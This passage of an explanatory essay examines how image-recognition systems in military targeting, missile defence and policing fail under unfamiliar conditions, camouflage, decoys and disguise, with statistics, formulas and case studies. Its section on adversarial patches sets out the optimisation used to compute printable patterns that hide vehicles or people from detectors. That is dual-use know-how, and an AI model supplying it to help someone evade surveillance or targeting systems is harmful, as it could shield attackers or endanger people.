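Bloomberg's Katrina Manson has since published a history of the project with figures by terrain. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in early 2022, the system encountered snow and Russian armour. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30%, and that the algorithms could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The snow is an example of covariate shift, while the wrecked tank is closer to a missing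 class if the training data held few or no examples of one.

"Accuracy" may not mean the same thing in all these reports. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% a week into the first combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. These could both be true of the same software if the 80% is the share of real objects that it detected, since Kraus's figure is the share of its detections that were wrong.

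There is little evidence since then. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of an area 10 kilometres by 10 would return about 1,000 errors. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Maven's image recognition, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them Maven's. Accreditation shows that a model passed the agency's own criteria, but outsiders still have no comparison with analysts newer than the one that produced the 60% and 84% figures.

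Manson reports that the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and has shown its top general an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. She told The Wire China that accuracy still falls short of what anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that automatic target recognition had not been successful aboard the drones she investigated.

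### Why confidence stays high

Most image classifiers end in a softmax layer. The network first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class it knows. Softmax converts the logits into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over the known classes. The system usually displays the largest share as its confidence. The formula has no term for "none of these", so softmax divides the full total among the known classes whatever the picture shows.

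A recogniser trained only on tanks, trucks and missile launchers might give a clear picture of a tank logits of 6, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 98% for "tank". It might give a combine harvester, which resembles none of the three, logits of −4, −8 and −9. Softmax again gives 98% for "tank", because it depends only on the differences between the logits, and the harvester matches the other two classes even less well than it matches a tank.

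Even with a fixed total, the harvester could have received a score of a third for each class, but training makes that less likely. Training rewards high confidence on the training pictures and usually includes no unfamiliar ones on which high confidence would count as an error. Some detectors have a "background" class or score each class separately, so they can report no detection, but they learn when to do so from the backgrounds in their training data.

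A common measure of the resulting gap is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers group predictions into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If every answer in the Air Force test had carried 90% confidence and a quarter had been right, the ECE would have been 0.65.

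In an early large-scale study, Ovadia and colleagues distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths and compared several methods of estimating uncertainty. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen using pictures like those in training, worked well on undistorted photographs but much less well under strong distortion. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, performed best under distortion. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were given pictures of letters, and most methods classified them as digits with high confidence.

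Seven years later, Lehmann and colleagues found much the same on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, which are networks that reduce an image to a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. They then added artificial cloud, blur and sensor noise to the test images. Average accuracy on clean images was 84%, and it fell as follows:

| Added degradation | Moderate (level 3 of 5) | Severe (level 5 of 5) |
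|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

Poor accuracy is expected under complete cloud cover, but confidence fell far less than accuracy, which is worrying. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04 on clean images, but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the encoders under the heaviest cloud. Testing on clean images did not help to pick the better-calibrated encoders, because their ranking by ECE on those images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud.

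Ensembles did not fix the problem here, which seems to contradict the 2019 result. They probably failed because all five members of each ensemble shared one encoder and differed only in the final layer, so misleading features from the encoder affected every member. A more complex final layer, based on a Gaussian process, roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The degradation was synthetic, and the researchers did not retrain the encoders, which might have changed the results.

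### Refusing to answer

Out-of-distribution detection adds a check before the label reaches the user, starting with a score for how familiar the input is. Softmax confidence is the simplest score, but it cannot separate the harvester from the tank. The largest raw logit is −4 for the harvester and 6 for the tank, so it does separate them. Other scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images.

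Engineers then choose a cut-off, often the one that lets 95% of familiar pictures pass. If a picture scores below it, the system withholds its label and sends the picture to a person. Engineers also report the share of unfamiliar pictures that pass, which the literature calls FPR95, short for "false positive rate". The name is confusing here because a false positive is an unfamiliar picture that the check accepts, not a false alert.

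*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) separates far cases, whose content differs greatly from the training data, from near cases, which are new classes similar to the known ones. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test of near cases using small everyday photographs. At the 95% cut-off, the paper's own method let 24.5% of the unknown objects pass as known, compared with 38.9% for a rival method. Both methods were helped by training on unlabelled pictures, a tenth of which came from the same collection as the unknown objects. An army meeting a new vehicle for the first time would not have such pictures to train on.

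Base rates affect refusals as well. If one picture in 100 is unfamiliar, 10,000 pictures include 100 unfamiliar ones, and the better method would refuse to classify about 75 of them. It would also refuse 495 of the 9,900 familiar pictures. Only about 13% of the refusals that reach the analyst would involve unfamiliar pictures, and the other 25 or so unfamiliar pictures would still get a wrong label.

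Lehmann and colleagues tested models that could decline to classify satellite and aerial images when their softmax confidence was low. Under the heaviest cloud, the models still answered for nearly every image, but only 15% of their answers were right. Shaya's test with ten withheld vehicle types is a similar case, since the network had seen those vehicles but never at the test angle. Shaya calls the resulting errors confident, but reports only which names the network gave, not its confidence in them.

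Near cases are hard because a network learns features that separate its training classes. A network trained to tell tanks from trucks keeps details such as tracks and a turret, but its training does not reward keeping the details that would distinguish a new kind of tank from the old ones. The new tank's features therefore resemble those of known tanks, and a score built on those features rates it as familiar. A detector can also miss the object entirely, drawing no box around it, so there is nothing to score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for unknown objects, counts these missed objects separately from those the detector mistakes for a known class.

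Some departures from the training conditions can be detected without examining the image. The angle of a radar image is normally recorded, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large. A similar check would probably have flagged the near-vertical missile images in the Air Force test before the program returned an answer. It would not detect a vehicle missing from the training data if the image was taken at an angle the data covered.

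### Larger models and retraining

Larger models pretrained on huge collections of images may generalise better, and there is some evidence for this with ordinary photographs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models became only slightly more overconfident when images differed from their training data, while older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident.

The results for overhead images are less encouraging. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 4 to 6 points higher than the network pretrained on photographs when the vehicle was blanked out, so it had learned more from the background. It was right 16.8% of the time in new scenes. Lehmann and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images matched general-purpose encoders on clean data but became more overconfident under shift. On two data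 sets where every encoder received the same colour images, the average ECE under moderate cloud was 0.44 for the specialised encoders and 0.25 for the general ones. The specialised encoders' features changed less when the image deteriorated, which may be why their confidence also changed less. A model pretrained on the right kind of sensor therefore still needs to be tested in the new conditions.

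Retraining has worked better. In Ukraine, Maven's team gathered satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and its contractors retrained the algorithms, sometimes overnight, according to Bateman and Manson. Detection scores began to recover. But collecting and labelling the pictures took time, and the war had already started. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. Pictures of an enemy's missiles from every useful angle may not exist, and simulated radar images still differ from real ones.

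Retraining can also create new shortcuts. A network trained on pictures of a tank column on a highway may learn to recognize the highway instead of the tanks, though nobody has reported that this happened in Ukraine. Shaya's experiment with the withheld vehicles suggests that if an army adds snow pictures of tanks but none of ambulances, the network may come to treat snow as a sign of tanks. Its errors on ambulances could then increase while its score on tanks improves. A retrained system therefore needs testing on the objects missing from the new pictures.

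## Camouflage, decoys and disguise

Snow or a new camera angle can make a classifier fail because the images no longer match its training data. People who want to escape detection can create this kind of mismatch on purpose, and change their methods again once the classifier has been retrained. Most of these methods are older than computers and require no access to the algorithm. A soldier hiding a truck needs only a rough idea of what trucks look like from the air, whereas someone computing a pattern to fool a particular model needs that model or a good substitute for it.

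| Method | Effect on the classifier | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the signal | Less of the target reaches the sensor | A net, smoke, a cardboard box | Miss |
| Break up the shape | The target is visible but no longer resembles the training pictures | Stripes on a truck | Miss |
| Imitate another class | The target resembles something harmless, or someone else | A soldier behind a cut fir tree | Miss, or a match to the wrong person |
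| Add false targets | Worthless objects score as highly as real ones | A wooden rocket launcher | False positive |

Camouflage lowers the score a classifier gives a real target, which is a reason to lower the detection threshold. Decoys are a reason to raise it, because they cause false positives. If an army uses both, its opponent may have no threshold that detects the camouflaged targets without also accepting many decoys.

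### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a US defence analyst, tells the best-known story of this kind in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to warn an infantry squad of approaching people. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that people are harder to recognise than tanks, because a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, while a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon.

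A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of an AI sensor to supply training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the sensor undetected, and all of them succeeded. The sensor stood in the middle of a roundabout, according to a book excerpt cited in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one stripped a fir tree and walked along behind it.

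This happened because the system had learned from its training data what walking people look like, and a moving box looks nothing like a walking person. A human guard who saw the box moving could have inferred that somebody was underneath, because boxes do not cross roads by themselves. Scharre attributes this ability to people's "much richer understanding of the world". The detector judged only resemblance to a person, so the strangeness of a moving box or tree did not affect its output.

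The story is an official's recollection, not a published experiment. No detections in eight approaches would be statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 30%, even if the approaches had all been independent, and those made in pairs were not. Neither account says how often the system detected Marines who walked normally, which would show how much the tricks mattered. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

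A detector trained on more varied pictures would probably recognise a somersaulting Marine. A Marine hidden in a box is harder to recognise, because no part of the person shows. A simple alarm triggered by anything moving towards the sensor might have caught all eight Marines, but dogs and blowing rubbish would also set it off.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Photographs of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white markings began to circulate in late May 2026. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified two patterns, fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both extending over the wheels and tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from British warships of the First World War, whose patterns made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. The paint on the trucks appears to be meant instead to stop software from recognising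 them as trucks.

Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its weapons was the Hornet, a US-made drone that reportedly costs $6,000. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone carries out the attack.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the paint may work better than many people realise. He told RFE/RL that it pushes the trucks "out of distribution" for the classifier. But he expects any one design to work only briefly, because a person can easily recognise a painted truck and engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of them. The Russians can then change the pattern, and the classifier would need retraining again. The swirls may already be such a change.

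Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said on Ukraine's Army TV on 3 June, as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks also doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms.

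Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, said how well the striped paint works would depend partly on how the drones combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, said the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat, because they do not change how a vehicle looks in infrared. Both comments appear in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report.

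Humphreys and Kolesnyk could both be right, because a strike has several stages. When software searches hours of video for possible trucks, stripes could keep it from flagging some of them to the operator, but they make a truck easier to spot if an operator is already watching the road. TWZ likewise suggests that the paint is meant to avoid detection during the automated search, and that it makes sense only where Ukrainian observers are unlikely to see it.

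None of these people has published a measurement yet. The photographs show only that the trucks and the two patterns exist. Humphreys is reasoning from how classifiers work, and Kolesnyk, who has an obvious interest in calling the paint useless, gave no figures. Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL only that its side was continuously adapting. Video of a burning striped truck would not show whether the paint works, because it leaves out the trucks that the drones passed over. A proper test would send the same drones over painted and unpainted trucks on similar roads and compare how many of each the software flagged.

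The evidence is slightly better for an earlier Russian measure. In 2023 crews began laying old tyres across the wings of parked bombers, and observers guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She was in a position to know of tests, but she gave no error rates and did not say that the tyres had saved an aircraft.

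An algorithm could learn to detect the stripes themselves, since hardly anything else on the battlefield looks like them. But Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Military and civilian vehicles share some of the roads under attack, so such an error could kill people. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector for military buses should not generalise to school buses. However, a detector trained that narrowly may also miss a painted truck.

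### Decoys and wasted shots

Decoys leave the real target alone and give the enemy other things to shoot at. NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 is the standard case, because investigators could visit the ground afterwards and compare it with the claims. John Barry and Evan Thomas, in Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000), reported the results of a US Air Force team that searched Kosovo by helicopter and on foot:

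| | Claimed by the Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO's review, September 1999 | Wrecks the Air Force team found, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

Yugoslav forces built fake guns from black logs and old truck wheels, and a fake missile launcher from metal-lined milk-carton paper. To protect one bridge, they stretched plastic sheeting across the river nearby, and NATO attacked this false bridge several times. Pilots usually stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and a log on wheels can look like a gun from that height.

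Decoys account for an unknown share of the gap, because several pilots could claim the same vehicle and some bombs missed. The last column is a minimum, since the army could tow damaged vehicles away before the team arrived. NATO's review accepted more kills because it also used evidence such as cockpit video. The decoys in Kosovo mostly deceived pilots and analysts, so the case shows that decoys can work on trained observers, but not how often they would deceive software.

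Ukraine's dummy rocket launchers fooled drone crews in a similar way. John Hudson's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (Washington Post, 2022) describes wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships armed with cruise missiles. Ukrainian officials said the copies drew at least ten of these missiles in a few weeks, though that count comes from the side that built the decoys. A US diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, which could reflect decoys, ordinary exaggeration or both.

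A worked case shows why even a good classifier struggles. Suppose an army puts out nine decoys for every real launcher, and its opponent engages 80% of the real launchers but only 20% of the decoys. Let r be the number of decoys per real target, h the share of real targets engaged and f the share of decoys engaged:

share of shots at real targets = h / (h + r × f) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

With ten real launchers and 90 decoys, the opponent fires at eight launchers and 18 decoys. This is the formula for positive predictive value in another form, with one important difference. In a school corridor nobody chooses the base rate, but here the enemy sets it by building more decoys:

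| Decoys per real target | Shots at real targets | Shots fired for each real target engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 9 | 31% | 3.25 |
| 19 | 17% | 5.75 |

With nine decoys per launcher, the opponent would have to cut the proportion of decoys it engages from 20% to about 1%, while still engaging 80% of the real launchers, for real launchers to make up 90% of its targets again. Whether 31% is tolerable depends on how many munitions it has. An army with plenty of shells may accept firing three or four for each real launcher it engages, but one with a few dozen cruise missiles may not.

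The calculation also assumes that the decoys differ enough from one another for the classifier to reject most of them. If a workshop makes identical copies, a classifier that accepts one will probably accept them all, and f could be close to 1. A tenth or less of the shots would then go to real launchers. But if the opponent notices a single flaw, such as the lack of a warm engine, it may expose every copy.

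### Warheads among decoys in space

Missile defence is the hardest version of this problem. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) considers an attack on the United States by North Korean intercontinental missiles. After the engines burn out, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The spent final stage, pieces of insulation and any deliberate decoys travel with it.

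A balloon can follow the same path as a warhead in space, where no air slows light objects more than heavy ones. An attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy, for example by enclosing it in a balloon like the empty ones around it. Air resistance begins to separate light objects from heavy ones at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, but by then less than a minute remains before impact.

Discrimination is the specialist term for distinguishing lethal warheads from the non-lethal objects that accompany them. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, defined it this way in 2010, according to *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)* (Aftergood, 2016). The definition includes debris as well as decoys, so the defender faces false targets even if the attacker did not try to create any.

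The larger of the two attacks in the American Physical Society study is a salvo of ten missiles. If each released one warhead and, hypothetically, nine decoys, the defence would face 100 objects. At the rates in the launcher example, it would fire 26 interceptors, eight of them at warheads, and let two warheads through even if every interceptor hit its target. Two nuclear explosions over cities would be a catastrophe, so a defender would want to fire at nearly everything. The United States had 44 of its main long-range interceptors when the revised study appeared, fewer than half the number needed to fire once at each object.

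The study concludes that, after about $400 billion of spending, no missile defence system has been shown to work against realistic intercontinental threats, and that US capability will probably remain low for 15 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* attributes this conclusion partly to the current system's vulnerability to countermeasures, but it is not independent confirmation, because a co-chair of the study also works for that organisation.

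The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 edition, citing a favourable report from the Pentagon's tester and recent successful tests, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "realistic". A successful intercept shows that the interceptor can hit an object after the system has selected it. It is evidence about the system's ability to tell warheads from decoys only if the test included decoys like those an enemy would use.

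### Masks and borrowed faces

A person can use a disguise either to avoid being identified by face recognition or to be identified as someone else. A wanted man walking past a police camera wants to avoid a match with his own photograph, and almost any change that lowers the similarity score will help. An impostor at a passport gate wants to match a specific person, which is much harder because the disguise has to resemble that person's face.

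An ordinary face mask can stop face recognition software from matching two photographs of the same person. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in NIST's *Face recognition accuracy with masks using pre-COVID-19 algorithms*, drew masks digitally onto photographs and tested 89 algorithms on one-to-one comparisons. The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked pairs. False matches stayed level or fell slightly, so the masks mainly caused misses. Developers have since trained algorithms on masked faces, and the figures do not transfer directly to street cameras, where a wanted person can combine a mask with a cap and a lowered head.

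An offender in Jacksonville, Florida, tried to arrange a meeting on the dating app Skout with an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. He disguised his identity by sending two photographs he had taken from another man's Facebook page. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that police ran the pictures through a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, and arrested the man it returned as a candidate based on the face match alone.

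The man was a 38-year-old assistant manager at a supermarket, with two young children. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from them. The case cost him $45,000, according to *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026). A police report remained on file even though a judge had ordered the case expunged.

The software had apparently made no mistake. The face in the photographs was his, and a more accurate algorithm would only have returned his name with a higher score. The error was assuming that the person in a picture had sent it. The result was a false positive for the investigation, but no test of face recognition accuracy would count it as one. A face comparison cannot show who controls an account, but the account's phone number or internet address might.

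Prosecutors have treated the arrest as a mistake. The lead officer is not on their office's "Brady List" of police officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. A spokesman said officers generally go on the list for conduct such as dishonesty, "not for mistakes" (Webster-Bass, 2026, *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*).

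## Computed patterns that make detectors fail

An adversarial patch is a printed or worn pattern computed to make a classifier err. The painters of the zebra-striped trucks had to guess what would confuse a drone's software, but someone with a copy of the detector can use a computer to try a pattern, check the detector's score and keep adjusting the pattern until the score drops. The patch can work without covering the object or hiding its outline, and a person looking at the same picture can usually still find the car or pedestrian easily.

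Some of these patterns hide more than 90% of objects from detectors on a screen. Printed versions have ranged from equally effective to completely ineffective, depending on the distance, background and detector.

### How the computation works

Computing a patch uses the same mathematics as training a detector, but the detector's settings stay fixed and the patch's colours change. For every point on the patch, the computer works out which small colour change would lower the detector's score. It makes all those changes at once and repeats the process many times.

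The attacker also wants the pattern to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet, and to survive printing. In general form, the computation looks for the patch δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

E[ s(x, t(δ)) ] + a × C(δ) + b × V(δ)

The first term is the expected detection score. x is a picture of the object, t is a random change to the patch's apparent angle, size and lighting, and s is the score the detector gives the object when the patch is in the picture. E is the average over many pictures and random changes, a technique called expectation over transformation. Without the average, the computer would tend to find a pattern that depends on the exact pixels of one photograph and stops working when the camera moves slightly.

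C(δ) penalises colours that a printer cannot make. A screen can show purer colours than ink on paper, and a printer replaces any colour outside its range with one it can produce, which may not have the same effect on the detector. V(δ) penalises noisy texture by adding up the differences between neighbouring points, so it is higher for fine speckle than for broad areas of even colour. A distant camera averages speckle into a uniform blur, and any effect that depended on the speckle disappears. The weights a and b determine how much of the effect on screen the attacker gives up for a pattern that prints and photographs well.

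The method is about ten years old. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes some of the early steps. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames and introduced a penalty for unprintable colours. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put printed patterns on road signs and tested them from different distances and angles. In 2019 Thys and colleagues used a printed board to hide a person from a detector.

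### Cars, clothing and infrared

More recent work covers larger surfaces and other sensors. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) computed a texture for a car's whole body and stuck printed versions on a 1:24 scale model. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed an upper-body patch that disrupts person detection by thermal cameras, which record heat radiation instead of visible light. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB computed clothing patterns of angular blocks in a few fixed colours, much like military camouflage, and tested them only on screen.

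Two of the studies report average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into a number from 0 to 1. The other two report a success rate, roughly the share of people the detector misses.

| Study | Detector attacked | On screen | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues, car | YOLOv3 | AP falls from 0.53 to 0.02 | AP falls from 0.91 to 0.28 on a model car |
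| Chen and colleagues, infrared patch | YOLOv5 | 81% success | 94% indoors, 82% in fields, 53% in a city |
| Yan and colleagues, clothing from a drone | Faster R-CNN | 93% success | Results in a chart only |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, clothing | YOLOv10 | AP falls from 0.70 to 0.26 | None |

The car texture was less effective in print, cutting the detector's average precision (AP) by 69% on a scale model, compared with 96% in simulation. Printing may not explain the whole difference, because the simulated test also included fog, darkness and views from directly overhead, and the detector already performed poorly on unpainted cars in those conditions. The scale model was photographed from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-size car, and a drone would often be much further away.

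Lighting also affected how well the textures worked. One rival texture in the same test left AP at 0.23 in normal light but 0.82 in low light, where it almost stopped working. The expectation in the formula is an average, so a pattern can score well on it and still fail under some conditions. Lou and colleagues gave extra weight to the conditions in which their texture worked worst, and simulated light more realistically. With their texture, AP stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 in all three kinds of light.

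The infrared patch's success depended most on the background. It worked better indoors than on the standard test pictures, probably because the indoor test was easy, with one person 2 to 8 metres from the camera. In a city, its success rate dropped to 53%. Chen and colleagues then computed separate patterns for fields and city streets, which had success rates of 91% and 80% in their own settings, but the field pattern's success rate in the city was only 31%.

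They also built a panel that can switch between patterns as the wearer moves. The abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for switching, but the results table for the panel itself gives 82% in fields and 56% in the city, almost the same as the fixed general-purpose patch achieved in both places.

The drone clothing is harder to judge because Yan and colleagues count every video frame without a detection as a success, even if the detector would have missed someone in ordinary clothes. People look small from a drone, so there could be many such frames. In on-screen tests, they also compared their pattern with four earlier ones. The earlier patterns hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in only 3% to 43% of cases. The weakest came from the 2019 work on the printed board and was repeated across the clothing. Its inventors had designed it for a different use, so a pattern's success in one setting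 is a poor guide to how well it will work in another.

The Fraunhofer study has a better comparison. The AP of 0.70 was measured on people wearing random blocks in the same colours, so the drop to 0.26 must come from the computed arrangement and not from unusual clothing. Giving the same arrangement different colours removed most of the effect, which could be a problem for real garments because printing, fading and mud all change colours. The researchers explicitly make no claim that the pattern would hide anyone in the physical world.

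### A printable decal on a roof

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it to measure how well their printer reproduced them. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the ones requested. The team then computed decals using only colours the printer could make, and without detail too fine for the aerial camera to resolve. The decals had to fit on one flat surface of a vehicle, such as a roof.

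The main test used simulated pictures from 19 to 63 metres above a city. The researchers computed the decals on seven vehicles and tested them on three others, in 2,534 pictures. They attacked eleven models and had full access to two of them. Four were detectors, and the other seven were segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to each kind of object instead of drawing boxes.

Any large sticker may confuse a model a little, whatever is printed on it. The researchers therefore repeated every test with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size, and subtracted:

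net success = failure rate with the computed decal − failure rate with the ordinary marking

Both rates include only vehicles that the model had found without a decal. The table gives a selection of results from a single run with the printer's own colours:

| Model | Type | Computed decal | Ordinary marking | Net, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
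| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation by text prompt | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| FCOS | Detector | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |

The computed pattern hardly affected the four detectors. In three of them, the ordinary marking alone accounts for about two thirds or more of the failures. The high figure for DeepLabv3 also needs caution, because that model found only 27% of the vehicles before anyone added a decal. Many attack papers don't report this comparison, so some of their success may come from the presence of an object rather than its pattern.

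In three examples of successful attacks on RetinaNet, the vehicle's score fell to between 0.42 and 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would have recovered all three detections but caused more false positives elsewhere.

The decal worked much less well from higher up. With the camera almost directly overhead, it defeated SegFormer-B0 on 69% of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres up, but on 18% from 30 to 40 metres and 4% from above 50 metres. It also worked less well from the side, with a success rate of 29% within 10 degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. Resolution is part of the reason. A two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide when each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, but eight pixels wide when each covers 25 centimetres, which leaves little room for a pattern.

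One decal also has to work for every vehicle and camera position. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 of the pictures, and these defeated SegFormer-B0 every time. The single decal defeated it on 42% of the same pictures. Illustrations of a vehicle vanishing completely may therefore use a pattern fitted to that one image. An attacker could not prepare such a pattern in advance without knowing exactly where the camera would be.

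The colour limits had a less predictable effect. Over three runs, the decal in printable colours beat one in unrestricted screen colours on three of the six ordinary segmentation models, but did worse on the text-prompted model and on two of the four detectors. In tests of eleven more palettes, the choice of particular colours mattered more than their number or vividness. The tests did not support the idea that duller colours survive distance better, and the study does not explain why some colours worked better than others.

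For the physical test, the team stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. In 21 pairs the scaled distance matched the simulated heights. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without a decal, and in all 21 with one. If the decal had a true success rate p, the chance of no successes in 21 independent attempts would be (1 − p)^21. Setting that to 5% gives the largest rate still compatible with the result:

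p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

This result is the physical-world bound in the paper's full title. It does not show that printed decals fail. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1% for views from nearly overhead, and at that rate 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The team estimates that it would need around 100 pairs to distinguish such a rate from zero.

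The bound may also be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from one position are likely to succeed or fail together. If each position counts as one attempt, the same formula gives about 35%. The one success in the session came from a closer position outside the simulated range, which fits the simulated effect of height. The researchers also warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, which they did not test.

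Other overhead tests have had mixed results. According to Shrestha and colleagues, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found printed attacks much harder than earlier work had suggested, while Du and colleagues reported in the same year that patches on and near real cars did work. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, conclude that printed patches can significantly degrade a detector's performance. But placing the patch beside the vehicle instead of on it worked best in simulation but not in the physical test.

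### Unknown detectors

The strongest results come from attacks on a detector that the attacker can examine in full. Armies and police forces have good reason to keep their detectors secret. If they do, the attacker has to compute the pattern on a substitute and hope that it transfers, or also works on the real detector.

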